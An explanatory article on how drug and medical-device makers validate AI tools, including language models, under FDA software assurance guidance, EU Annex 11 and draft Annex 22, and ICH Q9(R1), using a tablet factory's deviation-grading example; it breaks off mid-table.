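# Risk-tiered validation of AI tools in pharmaceutical and medical-device quality systems

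## What validation means in a regulated quality system

Companies that make medicines and medical devices must validate the software they use in production and quality work, which means establishing by objective evidence that it is fit for its intended use. This requirement developed around equipment controllers, laboratory systems and databases. It also applies to the AI tools, including large language models, that manufacturers now want to use for some of the same work.

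A tablet factory's dryer must hold granules between 55 and 65 °C, but one night it runs at 70 °C for twenty minutes. An operator writes up the event. Over the following weeks, somebody has to decide how serious it was, find out why it happened, decide whether the batch may go to patients and stop it from happening again. The quality manager would like a language model to read the operator's account, suggest how serious the event was, find similar past events and draft the report.

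### Deviations, CAPAs and the quality unit

The dryer's limits are part of the factory's quality system, which consists of the procedures, records and responsibilities a manufacturer uses to keep its products safe and to specification. Device companies usually call this a quality management system. Drug factories build theirs to satisfy good manufacturing practice (GMP), the binding rules for making medicines. When the dryer ran hot, the factory departed from its own approved procedure, which is called a deviation. Device makers more often speak of a nonconformance, a failure to meet a requirement, and handle it in much the same way.

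Staff first set the affected granules aside to contain the problem. They then classify the deviation, often as low, medium or high risk, which typically determines how deep the investigation goes. If investigators trace the cause to a failing temperature sensor, the factory opens a corrective and preventive action, or CAPA. The factory replaces the sensor to remove the cause of this deviation and checks the same type of sensor on its other dryers, which may prevent another. Later, it checks whether the CAPA worked.

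In a drug firm, the quality unit has legal authority to approve or reject procedures, specifications and batches. This authority lies outside production because production managers have an interest in shipping the batch. It also extends to changes in how the factory works. Change control is the procedure by which a firm assesses, approves and, where needed, retests a change before use. *Recommendations on Qualification and Validation* (2026), from the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of medicines inspectorates, says the quality unit should take part in approving every change control. A manager who wants a language model in the deviation process will therefore need the quality unit's agreement before anyone uses it.

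Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes a real tool of this kind in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A European drug company had built an AI tool that used an incident description and the reporter's answers to a few follow-up questions to propose a risk class and CAPA content. The quality team approved each classification, and each looked reasonable. Then a periodic review of several months of results showed that one site's deviations had all been classified as medium or low risk. The model had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging. Events received lower risk scores when their descriptions lacked words such as "sterile". Some of the packaging site's deviations should have been classified as high risk.

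### Fitness for an intended use

Nothing in Bhandari's tool had broken. It did at the packaging site what it had learned to do at the sterile one. Software can be fit for one use and unfit for another that looks almost the same, and for this reason regulators attach validation to the intended use: what a software function is meant to do in the manufacturer's process, as the manufacturer has written it down. Two factories can buy the same program and need different evidence for it. (A medical device has an intended use of its own, which is a separate matter.)

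A company must first decide whether its use of a piece of software requires validation. For device makers in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) explains which uses do. Software that automates production, inspection or a quality process requires validation, as does software that maintains a quality record. Supporting tools, such as those that test production software, also require it, though they often carry less risk and need less work. Software for email, accounting and general networking usually doesn't require validation. By that reasoning, a language model needs no validation when staff use it to write ordinary business emails, but it does when they use it to process nonconformances.

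Even software that never touches a tablet needs validation, because a factory relies on its process and records to know what it has made. It cannot test every tablet it sells, since many tests destroy the sample. The FDA gives the example of a purchased system for managing nonconformances. When a problem concerns product that has already left the manufacturer's control, the system prompts the user to decide whether the product needs correction or removal. If the prompt fails to appear, the manufacturer may not start a necessary recall.

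Under the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), the part of the EU's GMP guide on computerised systems, a system that replaces a manual operation should not decrease product quality, process control or quality assurance, or increase the overall risk of the process. In the tablet factory, people classify deviations today, so the factory can hardly show "no decrease" unless it knows how well they do it.

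A manufacturer must also keep its software in a validated state, which means that the software has been validated and remains under control. A patch, a new configuration or a new use can end that state. The European Commission therefore expects manufacturers to make changes only under a defined procedure and to evaluate each system periodically, including its current functions, incidents, upgrade history and performance. The error in Bhandari's case was found in such a review. The client then tightened its change control to require a formal change and an assessment for using the tool at a site whose data it was not trained on.

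The extent of validation varies with risk. Annex 11 bases it on a documented risk assessment, and the FDA's guidance separates functions whose failure could foreseeably compromise safety from other functions.

### Installation, operational and performance qualification

The traditional way to validate came from equipment, and its vocabulary is still everywhere in the industry. The sequence in PIC/S's recommendations begins with a user requirements specification, a document in which the factory sets out what it needs. Design qualification then checks, on paper, that the chosen equipment meets those requirements. Three stages follow, shown here for an autoclave, a machine that sterilises with steam:

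- *Installation qualification* verifies that the factory has the right machine, correctly installed, with its instruments calibrated and its drawings and manuals in order.
- *Operational qualification* verifies that the machine works across its whole anticipated operating range, against acceptance criteria fixed beforehand.
- *Performance qualification* verifies that it works under normal conditions with real or realistic loads, over a period long enough to take in ordinary disturbances such as stoppages and changes of staff.

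Each stage follows an approved protocol, and someone must formally release the machine to the next stage. The effort depends on how complex and critical the machine is, so PIC/S would expect more for an autoclave than for a machine that puts leaflets into boxes.

These terms fit software imperfectly. *General Principles of Software Validation*, the FDA's 2002 guidance, acknowledges that the agency and industry had tried for many years to understand software validation in the language of process validation. The terms work well enough for a deviation-tracking database. Installation qualification confirms that the right version is running on the right server with the right access rights. Operational qualification tests each function, checking, for example, that the form rejects a blank batch number and that an overdue investigation triggers an alert. In performance qualification, trained staff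 take realistic deviations through the system from start to finish.

For software, though, the sequence is more customary than required. PIC/S excludes computer systems from its recommendations and refers readers to the European Commission's Annex 11, which does not name the three stages. Under Annex 11, firms should be able to trace requirements through the system's life and show that their test methods are suitable, with particular attention to parameter limits, data limits and error handling. The FDA has moved device makers towards choosing tests according to risk.

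Operational qualification assumes that a system's inputs or settings have defined limits that a tester can check. An autoclave has an operating range, and a database field has a list of permitted entries. Free text given to an AI tool, such as an operator's account of problems during a night shift in the drying room, has no such limits.

### How a general-purpose model differs

Conventional software follows rules that programmers wrote, so a tester can usually predict the correct result from a specification and expect it every time. A classifier trained for one task, such as sorting deviations into low, medium and high, gets its behaviour from example data, and nobody can read its rules in the code. But it has only three possible answers, and the factory can score it against deviations that experts have already graded. A general-purpose model is an AI model, usually a large language model,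 that can do many tasks its buyer has not specified. Its supplier did not train it specifically for this factory or for deviations. It accepts and can return almost any text, and it may describe or grade the same deviation differently on two occasions. An employee can give it a new job by typing a new request, without any programming or installation that would alert the quality unit. This makes validation difficult, because the evidence has to concern an intended use and the model does not come with one.

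### Which rules govern whom

A tablet manufacturer and an insulin pump manufacturer could buy the same AI model and have to follow different regulations and standards. The table shows those in effect in December 2026. "CFR" is the US Code of Federal Regulations, and ISO 13485 is the international standard for quality management systems in the medical-device industry.

| Text | Whom it governs | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
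|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13485:2016, subclauses 4.1.6, 7.5.6 and 7.6, through 21 CFR Part 820 | Makers of finished medical devices for the US market | Binding | In force since 2 February 2026 |
| Guidance on computer software assurance | The same device makers, for production and quality-system software | Non-binding recommendations | Final; reissued 3 February 2026 |
| 21 CFR Part 211 | Makers of finished drugs for the US market | Binding | In force |
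| 21 CFR Part 11 | Drug and device firms that keep FDA-required records electronically | Binding, with some enforcement discretion | In force |
| EU GMP Annex 11 | Makers of medicines under EU GMP | Guideline for interpreting binding GMP directives | 2011 text in force; revision pending |
| Draft EU GMP Annex 22 | Makers of medicines and active substances that use AI models in critical applications | None yet | Draft; consultation closed October 2025 |

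For devices, the binding duty comes from the ISO standard. Subclause 4.1.6 covers software used in the quality system, 7.5.6 software used in production, and 7.6 software used for monitoring and measurement. A nonconformance assistant would fall mainly under 4.1.6. In February 2024 the FDA issued a rule, effective two years later, that replaced most of the old Part 820 with the standard, incorporated by reference. The agency regards the old and new requirements as substantially similar overall, so for a firm that had already validated its software properly, mostly just the clause numbers should change. One day after the rule took effect, the FDA reissued its software assurance guidance, replacing a version dated 24 September 2025. Device makers may use a method other than the one in the guidance if it satisfies the regulation.

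The guidance explicitly covers AI and machine-learning tools, although none of its four worked examples involves one. It excludes device software functions, meaning software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. A model that a company sells to read scans for signs of cancer is a device software function, and the company must validate it under the rules for designing devices. A model that the company's complaints department uses to sort reports about that product is a tool in the quality system. A company could use the same purchased model in both roles, but the evidence for one role would not be enough to validate it for the other.

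The FDA's guidance covers only the production and quality systems of medical devices, not drug manufacturing. The agency's device and biologics centres prepared it in consultation with the drug centre. A drug firm can borrow the reasoning, but it has to justify the result under Part 211. That regulation requires firms to record and justify deviations from their written production procedures, sets out the quality unit's authority, and calls for routine checks of automatic equipment, including computers, under a written programme. IFPMA (2026), an international federation of drug companies, notes that AI is a priority in FRAME, the drug centre's own work on advanced manufacturing. A prefilled injection pen is both a drug and a device, so its makers must satisfy both sets of rules.

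Part 11 applies on both sides of that divide. It sets the conditions under which the FDA treats electronic records and signatures as equivalent to paper, and it covers any record that another FDA rule requires. For device makers, these records include, in the FDA's view, documents that a firm needs as evidence of required validation. Stored test results showing that a model classifies nonconformances correctly would generally qualify, but a routine activity log not needed as evidence would not. The FDA does not strictly enforce Part 11's own requirement to validate record-keeping systems, but it has stated that firms must still meet the separate requirement to validate production and quality-system software.

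In Europe, two of the texts are still being revised. While updating Annex 11, inspectors working through the European Medicines Agency (EMA) decided to cover AI in a separate annex, Annex 22, according to EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026). The Commission put both drafts out for comment from July to October 2025. The Annex 11 draft drew about 2,900 comments, which the drafters had sorted but not reviewed in detail by April 2026, as Paris (2026) reported from an industry conference in *European GMP Regulations*. The Annex 22 draft drew about 1,300. It covers models trained on data and would exclude language models from critical applications, which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), a page on a workshop the agency held that summer,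 shows that EMA was still considering whether to relax that exclusion.

EMA had expected a final Annex 22 by the end of 2026, but Pharmaceutical Online still described it as a consultation draft on 4 November. PIC/S keeps its GMP guide aligned with the EU's, and the news it had published by 12 November included neither a final Annex 22 nor a new Annex 11 (PIC/S, 2026). Until they are published, a European drug maker that wants to use a language model to help with deviations works from the current Annex 11, which took effect in June 2011 and does not mention AI.

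## Assigning a risk tier to each function

The FDA's software assurance guidance tells manufacturers to base the amount of validation on the risk of each software function. One quality application may store training certificates and also decide whether a part passes inspection. If the manufacturer rated every function at the level of the inspection function, it would waste a lot of effort validating certificate storage. The agency accepts a single rating for the whole product in simple cases, where every function has the same intended use.

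Counted this way, the tablet factory's language model has three functions: it proposes how serious a deviation was, finds similar past events and drafts the report. The guidance is for device makers, but the factory can apply the same reasoning. One model does all three, perhaps on one screen, but a wrong severity rating has very different consequences from a clumsy draft.

### Direct and supporting use

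The manufacturer first determines whether the function is part of production or the quality system and, if it is, whether it does the work directly or supports it. Direct use includes collecting and processing quality-system data. Support includes testing tools and general record-keeping outside the quality record. Supporting functions generally fall in the lower tier, where a supplier evaluation and a correct installation may be enough evidence. The FDA recommends that the manufacturer document how it decided.

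The same product can be in direct use for one job and not for another. Rented cloud storage is in direct use when it holds required quality records, but the agency does not apply the validation requirement to it when it holds production data that are not part of such a record. All three of the language model's functions are in direct use because they process quality-system data and because the draft becomes a quality record once somebody approves it.

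### Foreseeable failures

The manufacturer then lists the ways the function could fail, such as a wrong configuration, a security breach, corrupted data or an operator's mistake. The FDA asks for failures that are reasonably foreseeable, even if they may not be likely, and gives the example of a power outage during the life of a system. This analysis is separate from the risk analysis of the device itself under ISO 14971, the international standard for medical-device risk management.

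An AI tool's errors can be "foreseeable" even when they are rare. If a supplier shows that its model grades 99 out of 100 deviations correctly, that result helps the factory decide whether to use the model, but it does not lower the tier, because anyone can foresee that the model will grade some deviations wrongly. The failure at Bhandari's packaging site would also have counted as foreseeable, because a thoughtful person could have predicted trouble when a model trained at one kind of site was used at another.

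The agency does not apply this distinction consistently. In one worked example, it places a help menu below the upper tier because its failure is "unlikely" to compromise safety. Little depends on a help menu, but a firm that used the same wording for a language model would be reintroducing probability into its choice of tier.

### Where the upper tier begins

A function poses a high process risk when its failure may cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. The failure of a lower-tier function may cause no quality problem, or may cause one that does not foreseeably endanger anybody.

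The FDA generally places a function in the upper tier if it controls a temperature or pressure essential to safety, or if it judges or adjusts the process with little or no human review. Functions that produce instructions patients need for safe use, or that automatically trend data the manufacturer considers essential to safety, also belong in the upper tier. Functions that record process data for later review, route CAPAs or log complaints generally belong in the lower tier. In the tablet factory, report drafting would probably be in the lower tier too, as long as an investigator who knows the case corrects the draft. The search for similar events is closer to automated trending, and a missed match could hide a recurring fault. The severity proposal is the hardest of the factory's three functions to place.

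For a function with high process risk, the manufacturer scales its assurance effort to the medical device risk, which is the potential to harm a patient or user. For all other functions, it scales its effort to the process risk, which is the potential to compromise production or the quality system. Functions in the high tier therefore need different amounts of evidence, with more for those whose failure could cause severe harm. The manufacturer identifies the assurance activities appropriate to the risk, including any tests, and performs those it has not already done.

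The agency acknowledges that process risk lies on a spectrum but uses only two tiers. A manufacturer may call a risk "moderate" or "intermediate", but the recommendations for "not high" then apply. The agency says it is mainly concerned with functions whose failure also creates a medical device risk. The boundary between the tiers is therefore the point where a failure could affect patients and the measure of risk changes.

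A two-way split also suits a filing decision some device manufacturers must make. For a device with premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route to market, a software change that could foreseeably compromise safety generally requires a 30-day notice to the agency. Other changes can usually wait for the annual report. The drawback of having only two tiers is that a firm has an incentive to argue that a borderline function belongs in the lower one.

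### Restocking with and without a check

Two of the FDA's examples concern enterprise resource planning software, which companies use to manage orders and stock. In the first, the software automatically orders materials and delivers them to production, where a qualified person checks them before use. A failure could bring the wrong material to the line, which is a quality problem, but the person should reject it. The manufacturer therefore rates the risk as intermediate, which counts as not high. In the second example, the software also does the checking and no qualified person looks at the material before use, so the manufacturer rates the risk as high.

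The lower rating depends entirely on the human check, which the agency expects to work. Yet the agency counts any reasonably foreseeable software failure, however rare. A tired person missing a wrong label is at least as foreseeable as a power outage. If the manufacturer applied the same standard to the person as to the software, the first system would also be high risk.

The agency more likely intends that a manufacturer may rely on a check it has good reason to trust. If manufacturers had to assume that every safeguard might fail at the same moment as the software, almost any function would reach the upper tier, and the tiers would no longer separate functions by risk. Comparing the label on a drum with a list of materials has a clear right answer, and a factory can find out how often its staff get it wrong. Approving a proposed severity for a messy paragraph about the night shift is much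 harder to get right. Staff at Bhandari's client approved every classification and still missed the pattern until the periodic review.

A firm could also count one check twice. The qualified person's check lowers the tier, and the agency separately lists later inspection among the controls that can reduce the remaining assurance work. A firm that took both reductions would be relying very heavily on one inspector.

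### Two tiers in one nonconformance system

When somebody reports an event, the nonconformance system in the FDA's guidance creates a record, collects the necessary data and assigns an owner. The manufacturer rates these initiation steps as not high risk. If they failed, the workflow would start late, but staff would still separate the affected product, label it and alert line management, because those procedures exist apart from the software. The manufacturer gives the electronic signature function the same rating because its failure could put the firm out of compliance but would not foreseeably compromise safety.

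The manufacturer rates the product containment function, the prompt about recalling distributed product, as high risk because nobody can set aside product that has already shipped.

A person makes the decision in both restocking and containment, but human involvement lowers the tier only for restocking. A restocking failure puts the wrong drum in front of someone whose job is to look at it, whereas a failed containment prompt gives the person nothing to look at. A human check can therefore justify a lower tier only for failures that the person has a chance to notice.

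When a model grades deviations, the chance of catching a wrong grade depends on how the factory uses the grades. A specialist who reads every event in full can notice the error. But if the factory sends every event graded "low" for a quick sign-off, a grade that is too low also removes the scrutiny that might have corrected it.

### Data connections and reports

In the FDA's business intelligence example, a device maker uses commercial software to study its products and processes over time. It rates the connections to its databases as high process risk because bad data could distort the trends and cause it to miss a quality problem, which in some cases would compromise safety. It rates the reporting functions, which run queries, calculate statistics and draw graphs, as not high process risk. For these, it relies on the supplier's validation and its own evaluation and installation work, and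 does no further testing.

The two ratings are hard to reconcile. A quality manager can miss a trend either because the data never arrived or because the report added them up wrongly, and the result is the same. The ratings differ because the agency stipulates that, in this example, "the software is not intended to inform quality decisions". But if nobody uses the software for quality decisions, it is not obvious how a faulty connection compromises safety, and if somebody does, the reports belong in the upper tier too. Perhaps the connections feed other analyses, so that bad data would affect more than one graph. That would help justify the different ratings, but the agency does not make this argument.

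The reporting function's tier therefore depends on a statement of intended use. That is legitimate up to a point, because validation concerns intended use. But a manager who sees a chart of falling defect rates may well relax, whatever is written in the validation file. A firm that relies on such a statement needs a way to keep it true, such as limiting who receives the reports or occasionally checking how people use them. A general-purpose model makes this harder, because an employee who can ask it to summarise last month's deviations can also ask it which batches look safe to release.

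### Severity, probability and detectability

Drug manufacturers already have a common approach to risk in ICH Q9(R1), the quality risk management guideline of the International Council for Harmonisation, a body of medicines regulators and industry associations. The guideline defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Some of the tools it describes also include detectability, the ability to discover the problem.

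The guideline does not impose a scale, so firms choose their own. A common method scores each factor from 1 to 5 and multiplies the scores, with a higher detectability score for problems that are harder to detect. Suppose the tablet factory scores a wrongly graded deviation 5 for severity and 2 for probability. Detectability might score 2 if specialists reliably catch such errors, giving 5 × 2 × 2 = 20, or 5 if they rarely do, giving 50. If the factory set the boundary between tiers at 40, the same model could fall in either tier depending on how reliably the specialists catch its errors.

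The score looks more exact than it is. A rare failure that could kill (5 × 1 × 4) scores the same as a frequent one that hardly matters (1 × 5 × 4), so a sensible firm also considers severity on its own. With a new AI tool, the factory also cannot know the probability of a wrong grade until it has tested the model, but it needs the score to decide how much to test. It can start with a pessimistic guess and score again after testing. The device guidance avoids this problem by leaving likelihood out.

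### Model influence and decision consequence

The FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a different scheme for AI used with medicines. A firm first defines the question that the model will help to answer and the model's context of use, meaning its role and the other evidence that bears on the question. The firm then assesses the risk, plans an assessment of the model's credibility, carries it out, documents it and decides whether the model is adequate.

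The risk has two parts. *Model influence* is how much the model's output counts relative to the other evidence. *Decision consequence* is how significant the harm from a wrong decision would be, given its severity and probability. The firm rates the two independently and does not consider how it uses the model when rating the consequence.

In the FDA's manufacturing example, an AI vision system checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the decision consequence is high. Because the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample from each batch before release, the model's influence is low and the overall risk is medium.

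Measuring a sample produces evidence that does not depend on the model, unlike a person's approval of the model's output. But sampling detects some faults much better than others. If a pump drifts and underfills every vial, the sample will show it. If only one vial in 1,000 is underfilled and the laboratory measures 20, the chance of finding an underfilled vial is about 2% (1 − 0.999²⁰). The vision system is nearly the only safeguard against such scattered faults, so "low influence" understates its role.

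It is unclear whether the FDA's draft guidance covers a deviation tool. The draft concerns AI that supports regulatory decisions, but the FDA includes actions that firms take to comply with GMP. *10 Practical Takeaways From FDA's Biopharma AI Guidance* (Franklin, Dworkin and Cowlishaw, 2025) interprets the draft as covering activities for which firms keep records for inspectors, including manufacturing. The FDA excludes internal workflows that do not affect patient safety or drug quality, so a factory has to judge its tool's risk before it knows whether the risk framework applies.

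The framework was still a draft more than a year after its comment period closed in April 2025, according to Henderson (2026) in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*. The drug centre has also been planning guidance closer to the device procedure. In July 2026 it added a supplement on computer software assurance for AI-based systems in drug manufacturing to the list of guidance it hoped to issue that year, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*.

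### Critical applications

The European draft divides applications into two categories, critical and non-critical. *Annex 22*, the draft's text as published by the inspectors' scheme PIC/S, includes applications that directly affect data integrity in the critical category. That makes the category broader than the FDA's upper tier for devices, which excludes faults that damage only the integrity of a record.

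The draft does not define "direct", but it gives little support to the argument that a model has no direct impact because a person always makes the decision. The PIC/S annex is about critical applications, and it includes provisions for models that inform a human operator's decision. It allows for less testing of such a model if the firm monitors the operator's performance and keeps records of the review. These provisions would have little purpose in the annex if a human decision were enough to make an application non-critical.

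Ib Alstrup, a Danish medicines inspector involved in the revision, discussed the trouble with the term "critical" at a conference in December 2025. *Innovation and Regulation* (McGhee, 2026), a summary of the talk that does not represent any agency's official position, reports that reviewers had confused "critical" with "GMP critical". The working group was considering a definition based on high impact and low detectability. That would bring the annex closer to the factors in ICH Q9(R1), and a reliable check could then take an application out of the critical category.

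### One deviation tool under four schemes

Suppose the tablet factory uses its model only to propose whether a deviation is low, medium or high risk. A serious deviation graded "low" would get a brief investigation, and a defective batch might reach patients. The table compares two arrangements. In one, a specialist grades each deviation before seeing the model's proposal and then resolves any difference. In the other, a specialist sees the proposal first and nearly always approves it. The ratings come from applying each scheme's wording to the tool and are not regulators' rulings.

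| Scheme | Specialist grades first | Specialist nearly always approves | What the tier affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device guidance | Not high | High | Amount of assurance work |
| ICH Q9(R1), with the factory's line at 40 | 20, below the line | 50, above the line | Effort and formality, as the firm decides |
| Draft Annex 22, current wording | Probably critical | Critical | Whether a language model is allowed; how to test other models |
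| Draft Annex 22, definition under consideration | Not critical | Critical | The same |
| FDA 2025 draft for drugs | Medium | High | Amount and stringency of credibility evidence |

When the check is a formality, every scheme puts the tool in its top tier. The schemes differ in how much credit they give a real check. The device guidance gives enough credit to move the function out of the upper tier. The FDA's draft for drugs gives less, because the consequence of a wrong decision stays high however carefully people check. In the vial example, the tool's low influence reduced the risk only to medium. Under the current wording of Annex 22, a real check may not lower the tier at all, although it allows less testing.

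The disagreement matters most in Europe, where the current draft would bar language models from any function rated critical. A manufacturer that has already bought one will therefore be tempted to describe its review as better than it is. In the United States, a higher tier only means more assurance work for a device maker.

Having a specialist grade every deviation earns the function lower ratings, but the factory loses most of the labour savings it hoped for. Most factories will want something in between. A cautious factory could rate the function as if nobody checked its output, then lower the rating only as far as the measured reliability of its checks justifies. For the dryer that ran at 70 °C, it would need to know how often its specialists catch a "low" grade that should have been "high".

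## Choosing scripted or unscripted testing, and what the shift has achieved

Once a manufacturer has rated a function's risk, it knows roughly how much evidence it needs and must choose tests to produce that evidence. It can write test cases in advance, or ask somebody who knows the process to use the software and look for faults. For about ten years the FDA has encouraged device makers to write fewer scripts and think harder about what could go wrong. Several companies say the change has cut their paperwork a lot. There is much less evidence that it helps them find more faults or make better products.

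### Types of test and their records

In scripted testing, a person or an automated tool runs test cases written beforehand. In a case for the tablet factory's deviation database, the tester might open a new record, leave the batch number blank, press "submit" and check that an error message appears. Robust scripted testing sets out objectives, steps and expected results in enough detail that someone else could repeat the test and an auditor could follow it. Limited scripted testing combines fewer step-by-step cases with unscripted tests.

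In unscripted testing, written instructions do not prescribe the tester's actions. The FDA describes three kinds, drawing on an international standard for software testing:

- *Scenario testing*, also called ad hoc testing, works through sequences of interactions between the software and other systems, including its users. A tester might follow one overheated batch from the operator's first report to the quality unit's decision.
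- *Error guessing* starts from failures that the tester has met before or knows to be common. Someone who remembers an older database losing attachments might upload a very large photograph.
- In *exploratory testing*, the tester designs and runs tests on the spot, using each result to choose the next test. If the database accepts a deviation dated tomorrow, the tester might try to close the investigation before the event has happened.

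The FDA gives examples of the plan and record that would suit each type.

| Type | Plan before testing | What the record says about the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Robust scripted | Objectives, step-by-step cases and expected results | Detailed report, with a result for every case |
| Limited scripted | A limited set of step-by-step cases, their expected results, and the unscripted tests that go with them | Summary, with a result for every case |
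| Scenario | None | Summary of the features and functions tested |
| Error guessing | None | Summary of the failure modes tested |
| Exploratory | High-level objectives with pass/fail criteria, but no steps | Summary of the objectives tested |

Every record also includes the intended use, the result of the risk analysis, any issues and how the manufacturer dealt with them, a conclusion on whether the software is acceptable, and the tester's name and the date. For scripted tests, an independent person reviews and approves the plan when appropriate. The FDA prefers system logs and audit trails to screenshots, and sees no need to copy results that the software already stores.

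The lack of test plans worried some manufacturers. In a webinar on the FDA's draft guidance, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software* (2022), one participant pointed out that the regulation then required validation "according to an established protocol", which ad hoc testing might not have. Francisco Vicenty, who managed the FDA programme behind the guidance, replied that testers would still set objectives and document their work, and that firms had a lot of flexibility over what counted as a protocol. His answer fits exploratory testing better than scenario testing, because the agency's own table lists no plan for scenario testing. ISO 13485 replaced that part of the regulation in February 2026, which removed the phrase. The standard requires the validation approach to be proportionate to risk, which makes unscripted testing easier to justify.

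### A complete record

The guidance includes a sample record for a spreadsheet that a manufacturer built to graph its nonconformances. Slightly condensed, it reads:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Collect and graph nonconformance data from a controlled system, for monitoring |
| Risk analysis | Not high process risk, because other controls and inspections stop the release of nonconforming product |
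| Item tested | Spreadsheet X, version 1.2 |
| Type of test | Unscripted, exploratory |
| Goal | Ensure that users can correctly create, read, update and delete analyses |
| Results | Create, read and delete passed; update failed because of an input error, then passed a retest; calculated fields passed, with the deviation below |
| Deviation | The user typed text into a field that needed a number, and the row immediately showed an error |
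| Conclusion | Acceptable for its intended use; a new validation rule allows only numbers in that field, and the update passed all objectives on retest |
| Tester and date | Jane Smith, 9 July 2025 |

The useful result came from a mistake. A scripted test that specified which number Smith should type would probably have passed without revealing that the field also accepted text.

The record does not list the data Smith entered, so a colleague could not repeat the test exactly. It also does not mention any check of the calculated figures against an independent calculation. If a formula counted every nonconformance twice, the field would still update whenever the data changed, and a tester judging by eye could easily miss the error. A manufacturer can reasonably accept these weaknesses for a monitoring chart backed by other controls.

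### Matching the test to the function

The FDA generally suggests scripted testing, or a mix of scripted and unscripted testing, for functions with high process risk, and unscripted testing for the rest. In its nonconformance system, the manufacturer writes a detailed script for the prompt about recalling distributed product and repeats the test in various scenarios to check that the prompt works reliably. It uses exploratory testing for the steps that open a record, and has users try the electronic signature in scenario tests. For a training-records system, where a failure would damage records but not foreseeably endanger anyone, testers try to get around the access controls and delete the audit trail.

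These pairings are only suggestions. The law firm Hogan Lovells points out in *FDA finalizes computer software assurance guidance for production and quality system software* that the agency does not require a particular method for a particular risk. The FDA explicitly accepts that unscripted testing may suit a high-risk function better, and that a manufacturer may find it more efficient to automate scripts for a low-risk one. Both exceptions make sense, because the most dangerous fault in a high-risk function may be one that nobody thought to script, and an automated script for a low-risk function, once written, takes little effort to run after every software update. But such a script tests the same paths every time, as Wakeham, Vuolo-Schuessler and Wyn (2024) note in *Finding the Assurance in Computer Software Assurance*, so it can show that something has stopped working but can't find faults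 outside those paths.

*FDA and Industry Collaboration on Computer Software Assurance* (Moussally, Spiegler and colleagues, 2019) presented a grid for spreadsheets that bases the amount of testing on both risk and how much of the software the firm built itself.

| Risk | Used as supplied | Configured | Custom-built |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Unscripted | Limited scripted | Robust scripted |
| Medium | Ad hoc, with a record | Unscripted | Limited scripted |
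| Low | Ad hoc, with a record | Ad hoc, with a record | Unscripted |

Under this grid, a custom form that determines whether to recall a product gets robust scripts. A tool that uses macros to find complaint trends gets limited scripts, and a configured spreadsheet for graphing nonconformances gets ad hoc testing. A firm's own macros get more testing than a built-in sum function because nobody outside the firm has tested them, while the supplier and many other customers have already tested the sum function.

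### From the 2002 guidance to the 2026 text

The FDA's rule requiring device makers to validate production and quality-system software took effect in June 1997. *General Principles of Software Validation*, which the FDA issued in January 2002, explained how to do this and let firms scale the work to risk. In 2003 the agency narrowed its enforcement of Part 11, the electronic-records rule. Neither step changed practice much. Most organisations did not take up the risk-based option, according to the consultant Novak (2026), probably because they were unsure what documentation they needed and worried about compliance. Many took a screenshot of each step of every test case, however trivial.

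*Stop Validating Computer Systems to Death!*, a 2018 column by Matlis, put the cost of validating production and quality software at 1 to 1.5 times the cost of implementing it. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE) mentions reports of validation costing twice as much as the basic system. The burden of validation also discouraged firms from buying software and updating what they had. Members of a joint industry and FDA team recalled a company that decided against an inexpensive data-analysis tool because validating it would cost too much. They also said that firms were slow to install security patches because each one could require validating the software again.

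The FDA described a related problem in 2011, when it reported that too much focus on compliance could draw money and management attention away from quality. It set up a programme called Case for Quality, and in March 2016 it launched a pilot on software validation. According to Citeline's *US FDA Pilot Program Speeds Off-The-Shelf Software Validation*, one idea under review was to let device makers rely on suppliers' own validation for low-risk functions. The agency also visited factories, exchanged information with car and electronics makers, and consulted manufacturers through the Medical Device Innovation Consortium, a partnership between the FDA and industry.

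In November 2019 the joint team, which had been promoting the new approach for more than two years, asked the FDA to publish its draft. The Industry–FDA CSV Team's *Removing Barriers To Technology Adoption* (2019) lists 23 members (CSV stands for computer system validation, the usual name for the traditional approach). Most worked for device and drug companies, and one worked for the FDA. Three worked for Siemens, which sells manufacturing software, and one for Compliance Group, a consultancy. The FDA had listed the draft for fiscal year 2019 but did not publish it until September 2022. According to the law firm King & Spalding, this followed about six years of deliberation and a delay caused by the pandemic. The FDA published the final text in September 2025. The February 2026 reissue mainly aligned the references with ISO 13485 and did not change the risk-based method.

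### Critical thinking in GAMP 5

Drug companies could also consult GAMP 5, ISPE's guide to computerised systems. ISPE published the first edition in 2008 and the second in 2022, and the FDA's guidance refers readers to the second. The guide's leaders consider it fully aligned with the FDA's approach. They urge firms to practise "critical thinking", meaning using knowledge of the product and process to decide what could go wrong and which activities would reveal it, instead of completing the same documents for every system.

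Suppose the tablet factory is testing its deviation database. A standard template might include a test of every drop-down menu. Somebody who knows the drying room might ask what happens when one faulty sensor affects three batches but the form accepts only one batch number. Testing that case deserves more time than testing the menus, especially if the supplier has already tested them.

Wakeham and colleagues apply the same reasoning to other validation work. A firm should audit a supplier, for example, only if the findings will change what the firm itself does. They want quality, IT and validation staff to assess risks with the owner of the business process, and the quality function to become less of a gatekeeper that approves formal documents. They also warn firms against using critical thinking to take shortcuts, since it should strengthen the controls on a process.

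An inspector can quickly see whether every step in a script has an expected result and a signature, but needs to understand the process to judge whether a team asked the right questions. Firms can also complete a risk assessment without thinking carefully. ISPE found that some treated it as a box-ticking exercise that had no influence on what they tested. ISPE also holds that the 2008 edition already supported the newer approach, so publishing good advice was evidently not enough to change what firms did.

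### Evidence of less paper

The best-known results come from companies that worked with the joint team or followed its recommendations.

| Company and system | Comparison | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Scientific, calibration and maintenance software | None; old method only | 1,196 test cases, more than 200 errors in the protocols, no software defects | Industry–FDA CSV Team |
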